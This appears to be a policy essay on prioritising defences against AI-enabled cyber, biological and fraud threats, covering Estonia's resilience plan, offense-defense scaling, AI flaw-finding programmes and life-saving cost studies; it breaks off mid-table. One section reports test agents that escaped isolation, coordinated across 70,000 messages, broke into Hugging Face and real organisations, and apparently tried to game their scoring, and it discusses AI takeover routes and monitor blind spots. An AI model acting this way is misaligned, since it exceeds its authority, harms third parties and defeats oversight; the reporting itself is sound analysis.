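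For some harms, attackers don't need a large model. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then broke real disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into tasks and estimated how much computing each would take with models of under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten older Nvidia chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough even for the highest estimates.

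Puri grants that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns, and that developers may have tuned models to score well on the tests. His stronger argument is that typical business and academic uses, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit on computing strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work first.

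Source-level measures are thus weakest against fraud and manipulation, where a small model may be enough. They are stronger where an attacker needs abilities that only the newest models have, though in cyber the newest models' lead currently lasts about half a year. They matter most for AI systems that act without authorisation, because these systems can start causing harm before they are released.

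### Defences against a whole class of threat

Some defences work against every threat that uses the same mechanism, including threats that nobody has identified. Memory-safe programming languages are one example. In a language such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers use such mistakes to run their own code. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after its developers moved most new code to memory-safe languages.

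This protection keeps the flaw out of the code, so defenders don't have to find it before an attacker's AI does. But it has no effect on stolen passwords or phishing, two of the four routes by which most incidents at large British organisations begin. Old code without this protection also remains in use for years.

The widest class of biological threats is pathogens that spread through the air. An infected person in a closed room breathes out particles, and ventilation, filters and settling remove them. In a well-mixed room, the concentration ends up proportional to the release rate divided by the removal rate. If better ventilation or filtering raises total removal from two room volumes an hour to eight, everyone in the room breathes in about a quarter as many particles, whatever the pathogen. People who stand close together benefit less, because particles pass between them before the air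 has mixed.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and 60% of infections happen in rooms where better air removes three quarters of the risk. The number falls to

3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 1.65

and the disease still spreads. If masks then halve the remaining transmission, it falls to about 0.83 and the outbreak shrinks. Buterin imagines a similar combination in 2042: air filtering has already cut transmission a good deal, and it is enough that 60% of people wear masks when a sensor detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. This is a story, without data behind it, but the arithmetic shows how it could work.

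Good protective equipment can reduce the risk by more than half. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants to a tenth. A government could stockpile respirators for the people who run hospitals and power stations. Masks and clean air also reduce ordinary influenza, so they have some benefit even if nobody attacks.

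If a defence blocks airborne pathogens, an attacker could switch to one that spreads through food, water or insects. The defence would still have succeeded, because these diseases are usually easier to contain than airborne ones. Threat substitution is much less worrying when a defence blocks the worst options.

### Keeping essential functions running

Backups, fallback systems and emergency services help after something has gone wrong, often regardless of the cause. An offline copy of a hospital's records is as useful after a fire as after a ransomware attack. Estonia has the most developed recent plan for applying this idea to a whole country. In 2007 it suffered 22 days of cyberattacks, which its authorities later attributed to Russia.

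In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) assume that most countries now face more attacks than they can defend against. They argue that a state that protects every system to the same standard protects none of them well. They propose that it define a "Minimum Viable State", the few functions that must keep working under sustained attack, and set out the list in law or at least in a national strategy.

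A function belongs on the list only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something like life, public order or the payment system. Political importance isn't enough. A service that can run acceptably in a reduced form goes in a lower tier. The state should also cap the length of the list. Without such rules, every ministry would probably ask for its own systems to be included.

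| Tier | Examples | Tolerable disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population and property registers, control of the power grid and water, emergency lines, core payments | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, transport, most health services, large banks | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small firms, local-government offices, consumer services | Best effort, within limits |

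For each function in the top tier, the state records what it depends on, who supplies it and what the country will use if the supply fails. The state must also practise switching to that fallback on a published schedule, because Raieste and colleagues think an untested fallback can't be relied on. The lower tiers still get some protection. Raieste and colleagues want minimum security standards throughout the economy, partly because attackers can enter through a neglected system and move on to an essential one. The doctrine therefore supports defending some functions more than others, but gives little support to leaving any entirely undefended.

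They accept that some attacks will succeed and aim to keep those attacks from being decisive. Services outside the core may fail for a while, as long as they recover on a known timetable and the government tells the public what is down. Much of the political damage from an attack comes from lost trust, so they also want the government to disclose serious incidents within 24 hours.

The plan is not yet policy. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presents the white paper as a contribution to debate, and the lead author works for Nortal, a company that sells digital systems to governments. In related work, Estonia is already preparing to run its critical digital services from other countries, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *Estonia prepares public services to operate abroad in case of occupation*. It already keeps copies of its registers and laws in Luxembourg.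 These copies would be useful after an invasion, a cyberattack or the destruction of a data centre. A ministry adviser quoted in Інше ТВ's *Естонія створює цифрову копію самої себе* (2026) concedes that no country can foresee or remove every risk, and says that Estonia needs a reliable base from which to rebuild.

The Estonian approach still requires a government to choose, but among functions rather than threats. This choice should be easier to get right because the government mainly has to know what its own society depends on. To rank threats, it would have to guess what attackers will be able to do in two years and what they will want.

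The approach has gaps, though. A backup restores lost records but can't make stolen records secret again. Keeping payment systems running doesn't recover the savings a pensioner has sent to a fraudster, and many people may die in a pandemic even if their government functions perfectly throughout. If an AI system permanently escaped control, normal operation might never resume.

*No Place to Hide* reviews research on seven global dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and finds no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best, but even it depends on trade and international cooperation. Geographic isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation help a country against several of the dangers, but many of these features conflict with each other.

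### Prevention, response and resilience

Each of these defences acts at a different point on the way to a disaster, so a society also has to decide how to divide its effort among those points. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) model this for the most extreme case in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. A catastrophe has to begin, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. Prevention, response and resilience can stop it at each stage, so the probability of extinction is

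P(it begins) × P(it becomes global, if it begins) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

Halving any one of the three factors halves the total, so the next unit of effort does the most good on the factor it would reduce by the greatest proportion, even if that factor isn't the largest. They conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

For example, suppose there are three layers of defence, the chance that each fails is inversely proportional to the money spent on it, and the total budget is 9. Compared with spending 1 on each layer, spending 3 on each divides the risk by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, while spending 7 on prevention and 1 on each of the other two divides it by only 7. The uneven split therefore leaves almost four times as much risk.

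The main objection is that the same threat may defeat every layer. If each layer stops 90% of catastrophes and the layers fail independently, 1 catastrophe in 1,000 gets past all three. But suppose 1 in 20 is a kind that no layer can stop, such as a hostile AI far more capable than its opponents. Then at least 50 in 1,000 get through, even though each layer still stops 90% on average. Multiplying the layers' failure rates is correct for any one threat if each rate is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed, but multiplying averages across different threats can be badly misleading.

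Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg recognise that the greatest danger comes from risks against which all the layers are weak. Funding general response and resilience won't do much about those risks, which need specific prevention. For loss of control, that probably means measures at the source. Their model also covers only extinction, so a society that cares about fraud or blackouts has to assess separately how much each layer helps against those harms.

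### Defensive acceleration and the shortage of time

Buterin expects broad defence to come from developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology. He sees three obvious ways an AI could take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defences would block these routes for human attackers as well as AI. This approach also produces tools that are useful in several areas, such as privacy-protecting cryptography, which could let people share air-sensor readings without revealing where they have been.

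He says the most compelling objection to his original proposal came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that it might work if strong AI were half a century away, but that strong AI could arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. Someone would then also have to slow down the dangerous technology.

Buterin would first make the users, sellers and developers of AI legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or laboratory would then have its own reason to secure its machines. If liability proved too weak, he would also support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and nobody could authorise one chip without authorising all the others.

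He admits that both are stopgaps, because a program that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. So if timelines are short, even the leading advocate of defensive acceleration relies on source-level measures to gain time.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, likes Buterin's vision but thinks it leaves out who will pay for it. Markets supply too little safety because its benefits are so widely shared. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin has since proposed a funding scheme in which human jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to the rest. The scheme might direct money well, but someone would still have to provide the money.

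Nielsen also doubts that anyone can neatly separate defensive from offensive technology, because most technology has both uses. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make and could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows whether any exist, but if they do, ignorance of how to make them may be the only protection, and defensive acceleration has no plan for preserving that ignorance. This worry is still a fair limit on Buterin's case, because a shared defence helps only against threats it can withstand.

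### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy, though they take a calmer view of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful technology that people will be able to control, and make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of measure they propose. Some protect democratic institutions and civil society, some build the technical and policy skills that any effective defence requires, some would be beneficial however AI develops, and some make sense only if AI stays under human control.

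The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restricting the spread of AI is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If one developer publishes a dangerous model, the restriction has failed for every harm that the model makes possible. With resilience, one bank's poor security doesn't stop other banks' defences from working.

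Kapoor also objects to restrictions on political grounds. According to Downes, he argues that extraordinary interventions respond to harms that people merely expect, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

The major objection Kapoor addresses is that resilience requires many more people to act. A legislature can regulate a handful of AI companies with one law, but thousands of hospitals, water utilities and banks would each have to find the money and staff to keep tested backups. The same shortage of money and staff makes it difficult to defend against everything. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They blame slow policymaking in the US federal government and say rules for AI companies are easier to justify than rules for society at large. They warn that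 governments that don't improve resilience now will be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions later.

Jackson argues that a modest advantage in resilience to repeated AI accidents could compound over time, so that a resilient country eventually overtakes one that developed AI faster. This argument rests on illustrative scenarios rather than measurements.

Time is the more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, which would give institutions time to adjust. But a criminal group can adopt a new model in a day, while a hospital must first go through procurement and training. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may still be right, because slowing down defence is especially dangerous while adversaries speed up. The case for resilience therefore doesn't depend on AI being a normal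 technology, but the case for relying on resilience alone seems to, since a society needs years to build the defences it lacks.

### When one failure removes many protections

Relying on one shared defence against many threats can leave a society exposed to all of them at once. Suppose ten separate defences, each against a different threat, each fail one year in ten, independently of one another. On average one fails each year, and the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 600. A single shared defence that fails one year in ten leaves the same average number of threats uncovered, but all ten are uncovered in the same year. That is much worse if emergency services can cope with one crisis at a time but not with ten.

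In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A single mistake did this without any attacker because so many organisations relied on the same protection. AI could create a similar dependence. Goemans and colleagues warn that if a few models become dominant, their subtle flaws will appear everywhere.

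Attackers also have more reason to target a shared defence. Raieste and colleagues want Estonian institutions to rely on a common set of services for needs such as identity, signatures and official registers, and admit that this would be the "highest-payoff target" in the country. They would still rather spend money on a few strong services than on many weak ones. To limit the damage from an attack, they would keep the services separate, so that breaking one doesn't break the next, and require more than one way to do each essential task.

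In 2017, Estonian authorities suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were. Such backups need to be built differently from the system they replace. If two systems each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down only 1% of the time. But if they use the same faulty chip, they will fail together, and the second will add no protection.

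Such duplication uses up part of the money that a shared defence saves. In the example with ten equal threats, the shared defence had to stop more than 24% of each threat to do better than three separate defences. If adding a second, independent version doubles its cost, the same money would buy six separate defences, so the shared one has to stop more than 48% of each threat. Duplicating a population register is probably worthwhile, because a second copy is cheap. A country can't build a second power grid, so it has to rely on backup generators at the places that need electricity most.

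## Can AI do enough of the defensive work to make choosing unnecessary?

Shared defences save labour because one measure does the work of several. AI could make that saving less important by supplying enough labour for defenders to deal with every threat. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announces tools for "securing every organization in the world", and Anthropic hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). But attackers will get similar models, after about six months in the case of cyber. Whether AI makes choosing unnecessary therefore depends on which side gains more from the extra labour, and on whether people can keep up with the work that AI doesn't do.

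### What happens when both sides do more

If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader goes through the gap. If both sides double their budgets, the wall can cover the whole border, and the invader may do worse despite having a larger army. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Growth in effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the attacker can look for gaps, but it helps the defender once the defender has covered nearly every point.

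They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. The average number that only the attacker knows about is then

S = A × (N − D)/N

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as safe once the defender has found it. In practice someone must also fix it, so the last two columns below replace D with the number of flaws the defender has fixed. The system has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same number.

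| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 | 475 |
| 900 | 90 | 495 | 819 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 900 |

The argument that AI will eventually favour defence depends heavily on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix all of them, attackers do best when each side has found half the flaws, and lose ground as both sides find more. If they fix half or fewer, equal progress in finding flaws never starts to favour defenders.

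It also matters whether the two sides find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, which would favour the defender. Anthropic now says that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. This overlap helps quick defenders far more than slow ones. Suppose both sides find the same 100 flaws. If defenders fix them all first, the attacker has none left, compared with 90 when the searches are independent. If defenders fix only ten in time, the attacker has 90 left, compared with 99.

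Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous. They think automation would clearly favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones. They don't expect this pattern everywhere, and think it unlikely to hold for missile defence.

### Do defenders always adapt?

A more optimistic argument is that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither brought down the economy nor been stopped by defenders. Reading a human genome has become roughly a million times cheaper without a visible rise in biological attacks.

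The usual explanation is that people respond to new dangers. Accurate rifles made it possible to shoot a president from half a kilometre away, so the US Secret Service put presidents in armoured cars and behind bulletproof glass. On this view, forecasts of disaster assume that attackers will keep improving while everyone else behaves as before. A new weapon would then cost society at most the price of the cheapest countermeasure, which may be far less than the damage the weapon could do.

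That limit is reassuring only if a cheap countermeasure exists and people can install it in time. The historical record also mostly concerns conflicts between states or organisations, which gain new means of attack and defence together. Lone attackers may have gained much more from new weapons. Modern firearms let one person kill far more people in a few minutes than a musket did, even though they left the balance between armies roughly unchanged.

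The blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence. The ratio of their costs depends on who is fighting and what they want, so improving it in one conflict can make it worse in another. In the blog's hypothetical example, a country builds an impenetrable wall against invasion. A neighbour has a contagious biological weapon that it has never used, because the disease might spread back across the border. The wall would keep the disease from spreading back, so the neighbour could now use the weapon more safely. The blog still supports some defensive technology, particularly against lone terrorists, but doubts that innovation alone will deter states.

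The historical argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent and mostly survivable, so defenders can learn from them. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because a society might not get a second chance to adapt. The absence of past attacks is also poor evidence that future ones are unlikely, because few people have yet had the capability to carry one out.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

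Before anyone is safer, someone has to find a software flaw, confirm that it is real, and report it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers then have to write, test and release a fix, and each user has to install it.

AI has sped up the first step most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

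Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Researchers gave models old source code containing 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and the much newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the newest models had probably read about some of these bugs, because they could recall most of the older ones without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. People can still help a good deal. Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs on its own, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check.

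Confirming flaws is slower than finding them. By May 2026, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model estimated. Anthropic later started a service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

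Models can draft a repair, but someone who knows the software has to decide whether to accept it. OpenAI cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of a year's new code. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

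Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will nevertheless have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will reach 30 days a year later. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws, but they put more pressure on maintainers who are already overloaded. Anthropic acknowledges this and plans to send a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where it can.

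AI has helped least with installing fixes. As the PHP flaws showed, some sites install a fix within hours and others never do. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and a capable model can turn that information into an attack faster than a person could. Releasing fixes sooner may therefore increase the danger to those who are slow to install them. Anthropic recommends established measures that don't depend on any one fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

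### Results of the early-access programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI's Daybreak also gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's strongest models. It includes Patch the Planet, in which human experts check findings and fixes before passing them to open-source projects.

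Anthropic's open-source figures for May come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and those for November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The October figures come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The last row comes from OpenAI's undated results page, *Daybreak*.

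| Programme | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source reports, May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 patched |
| Anthropic's open-source reports, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 patched |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scans, October 2026 | About 134,500 | Over 9,300 patches |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | 1,885 | 458 patches accepted |

If the first two rows count the same things, the share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled in six months, from 6% to 12%, while the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. The third row covers only 33 partner organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. One patch can fix several flaws, so that row doesn't give a repair rate.

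Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes a harsher view. In early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Over the previous two months, findings had grown by almost 12,000 and fixes by 15, while duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670. The record probably understates the fixes, since Anthropic updates it only occasionally and Garrity traced 442 published flaws to the company. Attackers had used only two of these, which he takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a security expert and long-standing commentator, also criticises the lack of detail and disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

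Repair goes much faster when an organisation owns the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls that number representative of the industry. By June, people using OpenAI's scanning tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool had automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. These are the companies' own counts, and they probably include many minor problems. Still, they suggest that AI can clear a large backlog when one organisation has the code, the authority and the staff. Open-source projects often lack the staff, and they can't make anyone install their fixes.

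### Who is protected first

Glasswing started with about 50 partners, which CyberScoop says included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. RTTNews names Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among them. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so the first 200 were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

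Access has since widened, but unevenly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers that replaced the original programme in October. Small security firms and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, while the highest is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids. In a test of multistage attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 4 of 50 attempts with the lowest tier's safeguards and 34 with the middle tier's. Many defenders will therefore get help with finding and analysing flaws, but little with rehearsing a full attack on their own network. This restriction is hard to lift, because an attacker who stole an account would get the same help.

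OpenAI has tried two ways to reach smaller organisations. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that security companies can use its models on behalf of customers who lack their own access. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy removes much of the cost of the model, but a water utility still needs someone to install the fixes and deal with whatever stops working.

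Uneven protection also changes where attackers go. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, half against large companies and half against small organisations, and a fifth of each succeed, causing 200 break-ins. AI then lowers the success rate against large companies to 5%. If the criminals don't react, break-ins fall to 125. If they move 400 attempts from large companies to small organisations, the total is 185. Small organisations then suffer 180 break-ins instead of 100, while large companies suffer 5 instead of 100, so the programmes would look successful to almost everyone who took part in them.

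Early access for large companies does protect others when those companies make widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every clinic that installs the update gets the fix, and a cloud provider can update its customers' systems without waiting for them. The gap will probably be widest for organisations that run old equipment themselves. Subsidies should go to them first and pay for staff as well as AI models.

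### Why biology is slower

A software company can send a fix to a million computers in an afternoon, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, made in factories and given in clinics, and AI can shorten only some of those steps.

Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public, so instant design would have saved two days of the eleven months before authorisation. The last trial began enrolling about 30,000 volunteers in July and produced its first results in November, because researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Better AI models may pick candidates that are less likely to fail, which would save more time than faster design, but they can't make an immune response develop sooner.

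An attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or a billion doses. The 2025 trial with novices suggested that, for now, the difficulty of laboratory work offsets some of that advantage. According to The Course Correct, Amodei sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, though he thinks future technology could shift it towards defence.

AI can do more before an outbreak than during one. It could help design vaccines for whole families of viruses, drugs that work against many of them, and cheaper ways to detect new ones. There may be far too many possible pathogens to prepare for each, but they spread in only a few ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning also suggests defending against those routes, since there are few enough to cover completely. People would still have to do the physical work, such as installing air filters in buildings.

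### Whether the defending systems are safe to use

A model that can find and fix weaknesses in a network can also exploit them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. In the same month, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations because of faulty test set-ups.

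These were tests rather than defensive work, and OpenAI says its specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. But the agents exceeded their authority while doing the kind of task defenders want them to do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment. It advises customers to keep agents away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, define exactly what the agents may do, and monitor them.

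This advice is sensible, but it limits how much labour AI can supply. Defenders can test a proposed patch in isolation, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote it. But installing patches and responding to an intruder usually require access to live systems, which OpenAI recommends withholding. The need for human review also limits AI's contribution. If an agent writes 200 patches a day and an engineer can properly check ten, checking them all takes 20 engineers.

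Monitoring also creates a problem, because the record of a defensive agent's work may list unfixed flaws in its owner's systems. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's answer, a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to keep customers' data.

Even AI developers seem short of people for this work. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would have had less reason to move so many people if AI could already do most of its developers' defensive work.

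### How far AI labour goes in each domain

In cybersecurity, AI already eases the shortage of people who can find flaws, and it could soon ease the shortage of people who can repair them. Organisations that control their own code may then have little reason to leave known flaws in place. Others will still have to decide which fixes to install first, and governments will have to decide which organisations to help. Those choices are easier than deciding which threats to ignore entirely, because a postponed fix can still be installed a month later, though an attacker may exploit the flaw in the meantime.

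AI can check every payment for fraud, but fraud has no equivalent of a software patch that removes a flaw for everyone. One bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. False alarms limit how widely banks can use such checks. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of the frauds but also flags 1% of honest transfers. Out of a million transfers, it would flag 90 frauds and about 10,000 honest transfers. A bank would need many people to review the flagged transfers, or customers willing to put up with delays.

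In biology, AI labour can't replace early spending on trials, factories and protective equipment. A government that expects AI to produce a cure after an attack is in effect choosing to leave people unprotected for the first months of the outbreak.

More AI labour both helps defend against AI systems that act without authorisation and adds to the threat from them. No team of people could have read 70,000 messages and files while the Hugging Face attack was under way, so developers will need AI monitors. But a monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same things, and every agent that a society adds to its defences also needs to be monitored.

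## How have societies divided safety effort among hazards?

Even with a great deal of AI labour, people will have to decide which defences come first. Societies have made such decisions about older hazards for decades, and researchers have checked how well they did. If effort were divided efficiently, moving a dollar from reducing one hazard to reducing another would not prevent any more damage. The marginal benefit of spending, time or labour, meaning the reduction in expected damage from one more unit of it, would then be the same for every hazard.

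### The cost of saving a year of life

Graham and Vaupel (1981) compared 57 American life-saving programmes and found that the cost of saving a life varied widely among them. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, compared 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on benzene. They took published estimates, adjusted them to common definitions where they could, and divided the net cost of each measure by the years of life it saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against accidents, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

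An expensive measure wastes money only if someone pays for it, so in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, Tengs and John Graham (1996) looked at how widely the United States had adopted 185 measures for which they had national figures. Experts estimated what share of its target population each measure reached in 1992. Tengs later explained the results in a report for the NCPA, a free-market think tank. These are some of her examples.

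| Measure | Cost per year of life saved | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Advising pregnant smokers to quit | Less than zero | 80% |
| Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia | $236 | 80% |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | About 55% |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | 3% |
| Limits on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | 100% |

The advice saves money because the medical bills it avoids are larger than the value of the doctors' time. Across all 185 measures, Tengs and Graham found no relationship between cost-effectiveness and adoption. Tengs estimated that moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus plants to sickle cell screening would reach the newborns who are now unscreened and save 192 years of life.

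Together the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham estimated that spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first would save 1.23 million years of life, about twice as many. They put the gain at 60,200 extra lives saved a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less. That reduction is larger than the original cost because some of the neglected measures save money.

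### How well those figures stand up

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) gives the most detailed criticism. Heinzerling is a law professor who opposed Graham's appointment as head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. It had rejected most of the others or never proposed them.

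Tengs replied that the study had assumed no adoption for only 20 measures, and that others might have been partly adopted without a rule. Even if all 20 were environmental, the study still assumed partial adoption of at least 59 measures that nobody required. Heinzerling finds it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. If she is right, some of the money that Tengs and Graham reallocated to better uses was never being spent.

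The study's own totals limit how much this objection can matter. The 139 government regulations in the sample cost $4.11 billion, or 19% of the money. Without that money, the remaining 81% could still save at least 81% of the 1.23 million years of life, because the most cost-effective measures would be funded first. That is about 990,000 years, some 400,000 more than the original 592,000. The objection could therefore remove no more than perhaps a third of the gain.

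The estimates for individual measures are also uncertain. One entry lists arsenic control at glass plants at $2.3 million per year of life saved and another lists it at $51 million, though Heinzerling says they are the same measure. So part of the range in costs comes from disagreement among analysts. The study also counts only deaths, so it omits any non-fatal illness a pollution rule prevents and any wildlife it protects.

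Discounting lowers the value of pollution rules further, because many cancers take decades to develop. Tengs and Graham reduce future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. Tengs argues that without discounting, it would always seem better to invest the money now and save more lives later. Heinzerling answers that if a society waits, it can't go back and prevent today's exposure to a carcinogen.

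The study doesn't support the claim that bad regulation causes 60,000 American deaths a year, though many people, including Graham, have used it to argue this. More than half of the possible gain was in medicine, and less than 2% could come from reallocating resources within the EPA.

### How the EPA's priorities compared with its experts' rankings

In May 1986, the EPA began a similar comparison of its own work to help it set programme and budget priorities. It published the results the next year as *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern (1987), who was the agency's director of policy analysis, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

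About 75 managers and experts divided the agency's field into 31 problems. Over about nine months, four groups ranked the problems by cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage, and welfare effects such as damage to materials. They judged the risk that remained under existing controls. The table compares some of their results with the agency's effort and with national polls.

| Problem | Experts' view of remaining risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
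|---|---|---|---|
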